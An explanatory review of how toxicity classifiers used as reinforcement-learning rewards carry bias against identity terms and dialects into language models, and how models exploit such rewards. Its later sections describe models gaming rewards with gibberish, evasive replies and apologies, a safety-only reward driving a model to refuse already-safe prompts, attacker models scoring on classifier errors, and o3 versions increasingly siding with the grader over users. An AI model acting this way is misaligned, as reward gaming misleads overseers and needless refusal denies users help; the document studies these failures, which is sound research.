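Even a reward with the right sign and the right goal depends on the classifier's accuracy. If a harmless text and an abusive one get the same score, training discourages both equally. The classifier has these errors before reinforcement learning starts, and training carries them into the model's behaviour. The model learns to write less of any text whose toxicity the classifier overestimates, and the reward does not penalise toxic text that the classifier misses.

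### Why harmless words get high scores

A classifier learns which words tend to appear in comments that raters call toxic. Many toxic comments attack minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" occur unusually often in abuse. Suppose 8% of all training comments are toxic, but 30% of the comments that name a certain group are toxic. If the name were the only evidence, the best score for such a comment would be 0.3. A good classifier also weighs the other words, but in a short sentence the name may outweigh them. Hartmann and colleagues recount that "I am a gay man" scored as toxic in Jigsaw's early tests.

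Toxicity labels can be wrong when the text is in a dialect. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) point out in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* that many raters don't know African American English and mistake harmless sentences in it for toxic ones. Adding harmless comments about a minority to the classifier's training data should weaken the link between the minority's name and toxicity, but adding comments in the dialect won't help if the same raters label them.

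### What the reward teaches

Suppose a model can continue a story with "My gay neighbour fixed the fence" or "My neighbour fixed the fence". Both are harmless, but the classifier gives the first sentence a toxicity score of 0.6 and the second 0.1. If the reward is 1 minus the score, the sentences receive 0.4 and 0.9.

If a batch contains one of each sentence, the average reward is 0.65 and the advantages are −0.25 and +0.25. Both sentences start with "My", so the two updates to that word's probability cancel out. At the next word, training makes "gay" less likely and "neighbour" more likely, and this is the main thing the model learns from the pair.

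The effect can be large over a full training run. If the original model writes the first sentence 10% of the time and the second 90%, the best policy with β = 0.2 writes the first only 0.9% of the time. The average toxicity score drops from 0.15 to 0.10. This looks like progress, but neither sentence was toxic. A reward of −1 for scores above 0.5 and +1 for all others reduces the first sentence even further, to about one text in 200,000. Guided decoding has the same error because its Q-values predict the same scores.

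If the same classifier is also used for the final test, the loss of these sentences counts as an improvement. Hartmann and colleagues describe a longer version of this loop, in which Perspective filtered language models' training text, labelled the examples for detoxification methods and then scored the results.

### Detoxified models and minority voices

Xu and colleagues measured this effect on GPT-2 medium with four detoxification methods: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, GeDi, and choosing the least toxic of ten outputs. None uses reinforcement learning, but all depend on Jigsaw's public comment ratings, as many toxicity rewards do.

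Xu and colleagues tested how well the models could still predict harmless tweets by measuring perplexity, which is higher when predictions are worse. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on tweets in white-aligned English, the variety associated with white Americans, and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities. The researchers had used Perspective to remove toxic tweets from the second set. This probably also removed some harmless tweets that classifiers misjudge, so the real gap may be wider.

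Xu and colleagues also compared tweets in African American English with versions of the same tweets in white-aligned English, so differences in subject matter can't explain the results. The original GPT-2 had about three times the perplexity on the African American English versions as on the white-aligned ones. As they increased the strength of GeDi, that ratio rose to almost 400. Some of the damage comes from training on forum comments and testing on tweets. This mismatch raises perplexity on all tweets, and may raise it more for a dialect that is rare in the comments.

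Crowdworkers then compared the detoxified models' continuations with GPT-2's on 100 half-tweets, 50 in each dialect. Every method reduced toxicity, but text quality was consistently lower for prompts in African American English. All the detoxified models tended to change the subject on these prompts, and raters preferred GeDi's text for relevance only half as often as on the white-aligned prompts.

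### Human judgement after detoxification

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) asked people to rate the output of detoxified models. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on web text, and trained other versions after removing every document that Perspective scored above a threshold. The strictest threshold, 0.05, left 22% of the documents. They also tested PPLM and an output filter. At least three people rated each of 300 continuations per version. The sample deliberately overrepresented high-scoring texts.

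The ratings confirmed that detoxification worked on average. But after strong detoxification, people judged most of the texts that still scored above 0.75 for toxicity to be harmless. One of these, a description of a beer, scored 0.90, and another, an advertisement for double bass lessons, scored 0.95. Several of the published examples contain words such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", whose opening letters match an ethnic slur, which may have raised their scores.

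As a model becomes less toxic, false alarms can become the majority of a classifier's high scores, even if the classifier never changes. Suppose 50 toxic and 10 harmless texts in every 1,000 get high scores. If detoxification removes 48 of the toxic ones but only two of the harmless ones, false alarms rise from 17% to 80% of the high scores, and a toxicity reward applied at that point would mostly penalize harmless text.

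Identity terms made up a growing share of the flagged text. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of all the original model's continuations and in 4.1% of those flagged with a score above 0.5. After the strictest filtering, it appeared in 30.2% of flagged continuations. The share containing "Muslim" rose from 3.9% to 11.7%. The model did not necessarily use these words more often, because far fewer texts were flagged. One of the researchers checked 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% unclear and 34% toxic.

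The dialect results show how far automatic and human measurements can diverge. Welbl and colleagues used tweets in both dialects as prompts:

| Measurement | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity probability, original model | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Toxicity probability, strictest filtering | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Average human rating, original model | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Average human rating, strictest filtering | 0.02 | 0.04 |

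Perspective rates the model's text as more toxic when the prompt is in African American English, but the human ratings show no clear difference. The human ratings could have missed a modest difference, because there were only 100 samples per cell and the standard errors were as high as 0.04.

Filtering also created new gaps between groups. The original model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Among the four ethnic groups tested, filtering worsened predictions most for text about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best.

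A small change in average prediction error doesn't rule out a large bias. Welbl and colleagues prove that if a filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, filtering raises the model's error per token by at most −ln(ε)/*n* for a text of *n* tokens. With ε = 10⁻⁸ and 500 tokens, the limit is 0.037, while the original model's error was about 2.4. A filter could therefore reject nearly every text about women without noticeably changing the average.

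### A reward model that also recognises groups

Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022) tried to correct the bias in the reward in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*. Their method, Reinforce-Detoxify, trains a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 with PPO. The reward model is BERT, a 110-million-parameter text-reading network, with six output layers. One predicts whether a comment is toxic, and another predicts the type of toxicity. The other four predict which genders, religions, ethnic groups and sexual orientations the comment mentions.

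A network that has to recognise groups separately should be less likely to confuse a group's name with abuse. Faal and colleagues train the network for two rounds on the five harder tasks, then for three rounds on all six. Only the toxicity output counts towards the reward. They subtract a KL penalty from the reward, and the penalty's weight β starts at 0.1 and adjusts to keep the divergence near 18 nats. The baseline is the reward for the text the model writes when it always picks the most probable token, so the method needs no value model.

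The test used sentence openings from Wikipedia about people of different groups. Perspective scored 20 continuations of each.

| Subject of the prompts | Toxicity probability before | Toxicity probability after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.525 | 0.022 | 71.2 | 77.7 |
| Men | 0.434 | 0.020 | 73.5 | 76.2 |
| European Americans | 0.374 | 0.018 | 83.6 | 83.3 |
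| African Americans | 0.447 | 0.018 | 83.4 | 78.2 |
| Asian Americans | 0.375 | 0.034 | 81.4 | 78.7 |
| Latino Americans | 0.430 | 0.020 | 81.1 | 74.2 |
| Religions | 0.453 | 0.020 | 71.2 | 95.1 |

Toxicity fell by more than 90% for every group, and most of the gaps between groups nearly disappeared. Religion was the exception in fluency, with perplexity rising by a third. The size of that rise is uncertain because the perplexity before training, 71.18, is identical to the figure for women and may be a copying error. The results also combine seven religious categories, so they can't show whether the model does worse on Islam than on Christianity.

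These results don't show that the reward model's bias is gone. A model that changed the subject whenever a prompt mentioned a minority would also have low toxicity in every row. Xu and colleagues and Welbl and colleagues measured how well their models predicted text that people wrote about minorities. Faal and colleagues measured the perplexity of continuations that their own model generated, which can't show whether the model has stopped discussing a group.

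It's also unclear how much the extra tasks helped. They raised the classifier's F1 for toxicity from 0.77 to 0.89, but Faal and colleagues don't report its errors on harmless comments that name groups. They also didn't train a language model with the single-task classifier for comparison. The training error doesn't stop the toxicity output from relying on identity. If a group's name correlates with abuse in the training comments, a network that recognises the name more reliably could even rely on it more.

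### Harms that survive preference tuning

Training on human preferences can be done without a toxicity classifier, but it also misses some harms. In *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) tested 16 Llama and Pythia models for bias against transgender and nonbinary people. Developers had tuned some of them with DPO on preference data meant to make them helpful and harmless. DPO has the same objective as PPO with a KL penalty, though it is not reinforcement learning in the usual sense.

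The models continued 90,000 prompts in which a named person discloses a gender identity. A classifier judged whether each continuation portrayed the person negatively. The table shows how many percentage points more often it judged the portrayal negative for transgender, nonbinary and other gender-diverse identities than for binary ones.

| Model | Original | DPO only | Fine-tuning, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
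| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

DPO alone clearly reduced the gap in the two Pythia models. When fine-tuning came before DPO, the gap grew in three of the four models. In Llama 13B, fine-tuning had already raised it to 12.3, so DPO added little. Ovalle and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning can teach a model to repeat harmful statements from the preferred answers, because it doesn't include the rejected answers for contrast.

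The classifier used to judge the continuations could overrate the toxicity of text containing words such as "transgender". That might explain part of the gap in the original models, but it is less likely to explain the increase, because the prompts and the classifier stayed the same.

Ovalle and colleagues also measured the reward that DPO implicitly gives a text, which is the log of the ratio of its probability under the tuned model to its probability under the reference model. They compared this reward within 15,600 pairs of stigmatizing sentences that differed only in the group they described. The sentence about transgender or nonbinary people had the higher reward in 51% to 92% of the pairs, depending on the model. An unbiased reward would give about 50%.

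Standard tests can easily miss mistakes that pass from a toxicity classifier into the trained model. Ovalle and colleagues reviewed the documentation of 15 leading model families and found that only Claude's developers reported testing preferences or rewards for bias.

### Missing context and disputed ratings

Because Perspective scores each text without its context, it also raises false alarms. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that it labels counter-speech, which argues against hatred, as hateful. A reward with this error discourages a model from quoting abuse even to condemn it. Welbl and colleagues' raters had trouble with similar cases, including quotations, sarcasm, rudeness about Nazis and neutral reports of crimes.

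Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective also scores only the first 501 characters of a text, and that its documentation omits this. That is a little over 100 tokens of English. Most experiments with Perspective rewards used shorter texts, but in a 400-token chatbot reply, nearly three quarters of the text would not affect the reward. Welbl and colleagues found a different problem with very short texts, where cutting the text off after a fixed number of tokens can leave part of a harmless word that looks vulgar.

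Rater disagreement creates errors that more context would not remove. Welbl and colleagues' raters had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is full agreement. If two of ten raters belong to the group that a comment demeans and only those two object, the comment's toxicity label is 0.2. A classifier that reproduces this label gives similar text a reward of 0.8.

Some researchers discard disputed comments. Faal and colleagues counted a comment as toxic if at least half its raters objected and as non-toxic only if none did. They left out the rest, about 396,000 comments or 22% of the collection. Their toxicity output was therefore never trained on comments that offended only a minority of raters, although the finished model may well write such text.

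### Weak coverage of other languages

Perspective's errors differ between languages. Hartmann and colleagues cite a Hindi insult that scored 0.10 while its English equivalent scored 0.97. With a reward of 1 minus the score and β = 0.2, the best policy would make the odds of the Hindi insult relative to the English one about 77 times higher. A multilingual model could therefore become polite in English and stay abusive in Hindi. Perspective also rates German text as more toxic than comparable text in other languages, so the same reward would discourage harmless German.

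Rectification's reward model could not catch threats reliably because they were too rare in training. Scarce data is also a likely cause of missed abuse. Testing only in English would not reveal either problem.

### Scores that change without notice

Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, used Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023, more than two years after the dataset's release. The number of prompts scored as toxic had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46%, though the paper gives it as 49%. The text was the same, but Jigsaw had retrained Perspective.

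Updated scores also changed published comparisons. HELM, a benchmark of 37 language models, had scored them at different times. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same output, 13 models got a different share of toxic text, which led to 24 changes in the ranking. One OpenAI model moved from 35th place to 23rd. Rescoring also lowered the expected maximum toxicity of UDDIA, a detoxification method, from 0.332 to 0.236, though it was only a few months old. The paper that introduced UDDIA had compared it with older methods using scores from an earlier version of Perspective, which made UDDIA look better than it was.

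A uniform shift in scores would matter little for reinforcement learning, because only differences in reward affect the best policy. But Pozzobon and colleagues found uneven shifts. After rescoring, UDDIA looked more toxic relative to the other methods, and further training on non-toxic text looked less toxic. An update to the classifier during a training run could therefore change what the model learns, and a sudden fall in the average score could be mistaken for learning.

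Pozzobon and colleagues advise researchers to rescore all the texts they compare, but nobody will be able to do this with Perspective after it closes. Jigsaw stopped handling requests for larger quotas in February 2026. At the standard limit of one text per second (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025, *Lost in Moderation*), scoring 25 continuations per prompt takes almost three days for 10,000 prompts and about a month for all of RealToxicityPrompts. A classifier with public weights avoids the problem because anyone can keep using the same version, but that version will keep making the same errors.

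### Are newer judges better?

Newer systems seem somewhat better in some respects but make the same kinds of mistakes. The most direct comparison is *Lost in Moderation*, which tested Perspective and four other commercial moderation services with five million queries. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest, but all five missed hatred expressed indirectly and wrongly flagged counter-speech and slurs that minorities have reclaimed. The services often relied on identity terms to predict hate speech.

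Guard models can check a reply together with its prompt, which removes one cause of the errors about context, but they can still cover languages unevenly. *To Lie or Not to Lie* (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 on prompts asking for misinformation. The model flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts in Igbo, a Nigerian language, but often 30% to 50% in other languages. This is indirect evidence about toxicity, because Llama Guard's categories only partly cover misinformation.

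Reward models trained on human preferences are also less accurate on dialect. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used software to translate 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer, into African American English. The accuracy of 17 reward models in picking the better answer fell by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. In one case, when a prompt asked for a partner's phone PIN in mainstream English, a reward model scored a refusal higher than an answer that revealed the PIN, but it scored the revealing answer higher when the request was in African American English.

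All 17 models also gave lower scores to the translated answers than to the originals. The translations may have sounded unnatural, since speakers of the dialect rated similar ones only 3 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models scored mainstream English higher, nine scored African American English higher, and two showed no significant difference. These models therefore show less evidence of a consistent bias against the dialect than Perspective, which scored 27.9% of Welbl and colleagues' African American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the white-aligned ones. However, the tweets in that older comparison were not matched for meaning, so differences in content may explain some of Perspective's gap.

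Bias against identity terms has clearly survived. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reward models by having them score every token in their vocabularies as a one-word answer to a question about the greatest thing ever. Words for minorities consistently got low scores. A small model built on Gemma 2 scored a neutral word for Black people −9.25, almost as low as "killers" at −9.31, while "love" scored above 4. "Pathologist" also got −9.25, so a single low score is weak evidence of prejudice. But the pattern recurred across models, and Christian and colleagues suspect it is a side effect of harmlessness training, in which mentions of minorities appear mostly in answers that people rejected.

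## How do models exploit a toxicity reward?

Many of a toxicity classifier's mistakes hardly matter on ordinary text, because few texts trigger them. They matter more in reinforcement learning, which samples thousands of texts and makes the highest-scoring ones more likely, including those that score well only because the classifier misjudged them. When this raises the reward without improving the text in the way developers wanted, it is called reward hacking.

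### Goodhart's law

The general principle is Goodhart's law, that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. This happens because selecting texts with high scores also selects for errors that raise the score. Suppose each text's score is its true quality plus an error, and that quality and error are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Texts that score 2 points above average are then, on average, only 1 point better in quality, and the other point is error. For texts that score 4 points above average, the error averages 2 points.

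In this example, selecting for a higher score still improves quality, but only half as much as it raises the score. The outcome is worse if most texts with the very highest scores are bad, because raising the measured reward then lowers the true reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines this as over-optimisation and calls it an extreme form of Goodhart's law.

Toxicity scores are prone to exploitation because most text is harmless to begin with. Once a model stops writing abuse, its texts still get slightly different scores, but a difference between 0.02 and 0.01 is more likely to reflect topic or blandness than toxicity. Further training still favors the texts with lower scores. It can also lead the model to write strings unlike any comment in the classifier's training data, for which the score may be meaningless.

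### What a KL penalty can prevent

The KL penalty is the usual protection, and the objective's exact solution, π₀ · exp(*R*/β), shows when it works. Suppose the reference model writes a certain meaningless string once in a million texts, and the string's reward is 1 higher than that of ordinary text. The best policy multiplies the string's odds by exp(1/β). With β = 0.05, that factor is *e*²⁰, or about 485 million, and the string makes up 99.8% of the output. With β = 0.2, it is *e*⁵, or about 148, and the string appears about once in 6,700 texts. At β ≈ 0.072, the string makes up half of the output.

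A gap of 1 is the largest possible when the reward is 1 minus a toxicity score. Ordinary text already gets close to the maximum reward, so gibberish usually can't score that much higher. A gap that large is more realistic for an attacker model, whose ordinary prompts get almost no reward, or for a reward with no upper limit, such as the raw classifier output in Hugging Face's tutorial.

The combined probability of the misjudged strings matters more than the probability of any single one. If 10,000 strings share the same error and together make up 1% of the reference model's output, they account for more than 60% of the best policy's output even at β = 0.2.

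The table compares the meaningless string with two other kinds of text, each taken separately. One is an evasive reply that the reference model gives 5% of the time and that gets a slightly higher reward than it should. The other is toxic text, which also makes up 5% of the output and which the classifier correctly penalises.

| β | Meaningless string (reward 1 higher) | Evasive reply (reward 0.2 higher) | Toxic text (reward 1 lower) |
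|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 74% | Practically 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.015% | 12.5% | 0.04% |
| 1 | 0.0003% | 6.0% | 1.9% |

At β = 0.2, the penalty suppresses the string, but the evasive reply still becomes more than twice as common. Raising β to 1 brings the evasive reply back to nearly its original rate, but leaves about 50 times as much toxic text. The penalty depends only on how far the model is from the reference model, so it penalizes wanted and unwanted changes of the same size equally. It therefore protects well against text that the reference model would almost never write, but gives little protection when the reward wrongly scores text that the reference model writes often.

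Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024) encountered the first kind of failure in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*. Their method resembles Quark, but it labels the scored texts in words, from "very toxic" to "nontoxic". They fine-tune the model on these labelled texts, without a policy gradient, and then ask it for nontoxic text. Even so, they found that GPT-2 Large needed a KL penalty to keep it from producing gibberish with low toxicity scores. With the penalty, the toxicity probability was 0.004 and perplexity was 12.31, compared with 11.31 for the original model. They give no figures for the gibberish. Their penalty weight of 0.05 is not comparable with β in the table, because they measure the divergence in the opposite direction, from the original model to the trained one.

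Abadal Lloret and colleagues dropped the penalty in their summarisation and dialogue experiments without losing fluency. They suggest this was safer because the models had already been fine-tuned for a well-defined task. In the toxicity experiment, the model only had to continue a few words, and almost any text is a valid continuation.

Developers can also penalise gibberish directly. Hong and colleagues, who trained an attacker with rewards for novelty, set β to just 0.001. At that setting, a one-in-a-million string needs a reward advantage of only 0.014 to make up half of the output. In their tests on instruction-following models, they therefore used a separate detector to estimate the probability that a prompt was gibberish, and subtracted it from the reward. They report that most prompts were then meaningful. However, one of their published prompts repeats the phrase "in any way" several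 times and makes no sense, so the detector makes mistakes too.

### Prompts that satisfy only the classifier

An attacker model is rewarded when the target's reply scores as toxic, whether or not the reply is toxic. Lee and colleagues trained and then fine-tuned their GFlowNet attacker against Llama-2-7b-chat, using a hate-speech classifier built on RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT. They then scored the results with Llama Guard. Of the four prompts they published, three ask for ways to hurt invented groups or people, and one mentions Nazis. Llama 2 refused all four in almost the same words. The RoBERTa classifier scored these exchanges between 0.72 and 0.96, while Llama Guard scored them between 0.00 and 0.02.

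The refusals repeat violent words from the requests, which may have raised their scores. In Lee and colleagues' formula, the classifier also takes the prompt as input, so the attacker's own text may have raised the score. In that case, an attacker can get a high reward by writing hateful prompts that have no effect on the target. Attackers trained with REINFORCE and attackers trained with PPO plus novelty rewards had the same problem against both Llama 2 and Gemma-2b-it. The reward was therefore the cause, and a different training algorithm would not have fixed the problem.

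With Llama Guard, a stronger classifier, as the reward, the attacker found prompts that the targets answered instead of refusing. But Llama Guard also supplied the final test scores, so those scores can't be used to identify prompts that exploit its own errors. The new reward also directed the search towards a different kind of harm. The published successes against Gemma-2b-it include calm answers about manipulating financial records, which scored 0.97, and about growing marijuana, which scored 0.96. Neither is toxic in the sense of rude or disrespectful.

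Hong and colleagues used the same type of RoBERTa classifier and reached a more reassuring conclusion. They tested whether other classifiers agreed with it about replies from Dolly-v2-7B, an instruction-following model from the company Databricks. RoBERTa's scores had a correlation of 0.95 with those of one other toxicity classifier and 0.92 with those of a second. The researchers also had GPT-4 judge 3,000 replies from each red-teaming method:

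| | RoBERTa: not toxic | RoBERTa: toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: not toxic | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4: toxic | 3.6% | 23.6% |

RoBERTa and GPT-4 agreed on about 76% of replies. However, GPT-4 confirmed only 53% of the replies that RoBERTa called toxic, which are the ones that earn the attacker its reward. Hong and colleagues report a precision of 0.71, but in their table that figure is only the share of replies GPT-4 called non-toxic that RoBERTa also called non-toxic. GPT-4 was told to count any text that could make anyone uncomfortable as toxic, so the gap is unlikely to be due to GPT-4 defining toxicity too narrowly.

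The choice of target model probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Dolly often answered offensive prompts offensively, which made many of its high toxicity scores correct. Llama 2 mostly refused, so the classifier's mistakes were the easiest source of reward. A classifier that works well enough for testing a weak model can therefore fail on a safer one.

Hong and colleagues' experiment on Llama 2 supports this explanation. They used the second of the two comparison classifiers, which was trained on ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that includes implicit hate speech. It gave 0.99 to a polite reply saying that cats can't be friends with humans, and 0.94 to one saying that a language model can't become a doctor. The researchers had instructed Llama 2 to explain whenever a question made no sense. Many of its explanations said that some person or animal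 couldn't do something, and the classifier may have misclassified such sentences as demeaning claims about groups.

The team also asked 16 people to provoke Llama 2 for five minutes each. None of their 100 prompts drew a reply that scored above 0.5, whereas the attacker found 196 prompts that counted as successful. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that automated testing finds failures people miss. It is also possible that the people were trying to get real insults and Llama 2 gave none, while the attacker could succeed with any reply the classifier misjudged as toxic.

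An ensemble, which combines the scores of several classifiers, should make such mistakes harder to exploit, especially when the classifiers err on different texts. Suppose three classifiers each flag 2% of harmless replies by mistake, and the attacker is rewarded only when all three flag a reply. The attacker can then exploit only 8 harmless replies in a million if the classifiers' errors are independent, but still 2% if they all make the same errors. The correlations of 0.92 and 0.95 partly reflect correct judgments that the classifiers share, but they may also reflect shared errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) includes ensembles among the remedies that researchers have tried with varying success. For toxicity, adding a different kind of judge, such as Llama Guard, would probably help more than adding another classifier trained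 on similar comments.

### Refusals, empty replies and apologies

A model can exploit a toxicity reward even when the classifier scores its replies correctly, because the reward doesn't measure usefulness. An empty reply or a polite refusal is harmless, so it scores well. In the Reddit experiment, single-step value learning apparently earned its perfect score by writing nothing, and with longer training the BlenderBot chatbot fell back on a stock question.

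In the Qwen3-4B experiment, a reward for safety alone raised the refusal rate from 12.9% to 96.6%, and many of the new refusals replaced answers that were already safe. Before training, 47.5% of replies were safe, so even if every refusal was safe, at least 34.6% of prompts received a safe answer that was not a refusal. After training, only 3.4% of prompts received anything but a refusal. If the rates before and after training cover the same prompts, at least 31% of prompts went from a safe answer to a refusal.

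A safe answer and a refusal both earned 1 point, so the reward did not favour refusing. The model probably learned to refuse the hardest prompts and then began refusing others too, because a refusal is safe for any prompt. Adding a penalty for refusals removed most of them but made the model's responses somewhat less safe.

A model can learn to avoid harm by being unhelpful even when its feedback distinguishes refusals from helpful answers. Abadal Lloret and colleagues had GPT-3.5 sort dialogue replies into four categories: harmful, harmless but not helpful, harmless and helpful, and harmless and very helpful. They trained one model with these phrases as labels and another with the same information as numbers, adapting an older method called SteerLM. The model trained on phrases gave 50% fewer harmful replies and 49% more harmless and very helpful ones. The model trained on numbers became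 less harmful by becoming less helpful, for example by declining to answer or changing the subject, though the researchers don't say how often it refused. Both models learned from GPT-3.5's judgments, so the difference seems to come from how the feedback was expressed.

In a related case, the reward itself was wrong. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to replies containing apologies. The language model apologised more and more, until training collapsed. They present this as a single case and don't say how often it happens. A toxicity classifier could easily favour apologies too, since they are probably rare in abusive comments.

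Huang and colleagues attribute this exploitation to the reward model usually staying fixed while the language model changes. As the language model's output moves further from the text the reward model was trained on, the reward model's scores become less accurate. Retraining the whole reward model at every step would take too much computation. Their method, R2M, gives the reward model access to the language model's internal states and updates only a small part of the reward model after each training step.

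The table shows results for GRPO with different reward models. The dialogue results are for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses a language model to compare replies and corrects for length. The summarisation results are for a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model.

| Reward model | Dialogue win rate | Summarisation win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
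| Fixed | 29.5% | 75.2% |
| Trained further beforehand, then fixed | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Only the scoring layer updated | 32.0% | 67.0% |
| R2M | 35.6% | 81.0% |

R2M did best on both tasks. In a parallel run with a different training algorithm, the reward model's accuracy rose from 72.3% to 78.6% on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, a dataset whose preference ratings come from GPT-4. Updating only the scoring layer improved results slightly in dialogue but worsened them in summarisation.

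One reason is that R2M creates new training labels from the reward model's scores, without new human judgments. In each group of replies, it labels the highest-scoring one as better and the lowest-scoring one as worse. If the reward model already ranks apologetic replies highest, these labels teach it to prefer apologies even more. Information from the language model's internal states may counteract this, and the rise in accuracy suggests that it helps in general. But the benchmarks measure overall quality and don't show whether R2M would have stopped the apologies. New human ratings of the language model's latest replies would correct such an error more directly, but they would cost more.

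### How much optimisation is too much?

Developers can stop training before errors in the reward start to lower the text's true quality, instead of correcting the reward. To do this, they need to know how true quality changes during training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied this with a "gold" reward model in place of people, because collecting enough human labels would have cost too much. The researchers trained other reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's labels. They then optimised text against a proxy and scored it with the gold model.

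The gold score first rose and then fell, although the proxy score indicated continued improvement. For reinforcement learning, the curve followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*),

where *d* is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and *a* and *b* are constants that depend on factors such as the size of the proxy. (The paper calls them α and β, but *b* has nothing to do with the weight of a KL penalty.) Setting the slope to zero puts the peak at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1). The curve returns to zero, its starting value, at *d* = exp(*a*/*b*), which is *e* times as far. Since the KL divergence is *d*², the whole improvement has disappeared by the time the divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

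Developers can't use the formula to decide in advance where to stop, because fitting *a* and *b* requires gold scores. The 2022 experiments showed a clear relationship between these constants and the proxy's size, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* points out that they gave no explicit law for the amount of preference data.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation also occurs in DPO and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. Quality, judged by GPT-4 instead of the gold score, again rose and then fell. The 2022 formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in *d* fitted about as well as the formula, so the data don't show that the logarithm is needed. Correcting for the length of replies did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.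 Smaller models, and models with a tighter limit on divergence, relied more on simple features such as length. This is consistent with the example of the evasive reply, where a small permitted change is enough to exploit an error on common text.

The same thing can happen without training. In best-of-*n* selection, a model writes *n* replies and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. More replies give the reward model more chances to overrate one. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

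For example, suppose a toxicity classifier ranks all of a model's possible replies from 0 to 1. A reply's true quality equals its rank, except that the top 5% are evasive replies with a quality of zero. Selection from *n* candidates then gives an average quality of [*n*/(*n* + 1)] · 0.95ⁿ⁺¹:

| Candidates | Evasive reply chosen | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.45 |
| 4 | 19% | 0.62 |
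| 10 | 40% | 0.52 |
| 25 | 72% | 0.25 |
| 50 | 92% | 0.07 |

Selecting from four candidates works best, and selecting from 25 works worse than no selection. The classifier's average score keeps rising as the number of candidates increases, so the score alone doesn't show that the results have become worse.

Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under conditions that best-of-*n* meets, true quality either moves in one direction as *n* grows or has exactly one turning point. If quality rises and then falls, it has only one peak, so a search can find the best *n*. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, does this using a sample of replies with both proxy and true scores. It can also tune a softer form of selection, in which a reply's chance of being picked is proportional to exp(λ · score), so the highest-scoring reply isn't always picked.

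They tested the idea on 60,000 responses to one prompt, after altering the proxy so that it was wrong only about the top-scoring responses. Even when the errors affected only the top 5%, tuned soft selection gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-*n* with about 50 or more candidates. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models on a larger one's preferences, sometimes with a quarter of the labels wrong. Some of these models led to over-optimisation, but choosing *n* or λ well avoided the decline in true reward. When a proxy consistently disagreed with the true reward, it was best not to select at all.

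The drawback is that somebody has to supply the true scores. For a toxicity reward, people could rate a sample of replies once, and developers could use those ratings to choose *n*. Early stopping applies the same idea to training, by keeping the version of the model that scores best on independent ratings instead of the last one. The BlenderBot chatbot, for example, was at its best early in training. Stopping early limits the damage from a bad reward, but it also gives up any real improvement from further training with a better reward.

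### Models that try to please the grader

All the exploits so far could arise through trial and error, where the model happens to write something that scores well and training makes it more common. A model could also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and providing that, which researchers call reward-seeking.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a well-behaved one act alike whenever the grader rewards what developers want. In July 2026, researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for deceptive behaviour, published a test that distinguishes them (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*). The researchers fine-tuned a model on invented documents that led it to believe its grader preferred one kind of behaviour and users or developers preferred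 another. They then measured how often the model followed each preference.

The two beliefs need to conflict, as the accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), illustrates with two equivalent ways of writing a loop in a program. If a model learns only that the grader likes one of them and starts using it, it may be doing so to satisfy the grader or because it assumes users like it too. If the model also believes that users prefer the other way, its choice shows whose preference it follows.

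Højmark and colleagues applied the test to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more often than earlier ones. This is only indirect evidence about toxicity rewards, because o3 was not learning from a toxicity score. It also doesn't show how common reward-seeking is in models that have had safety training.

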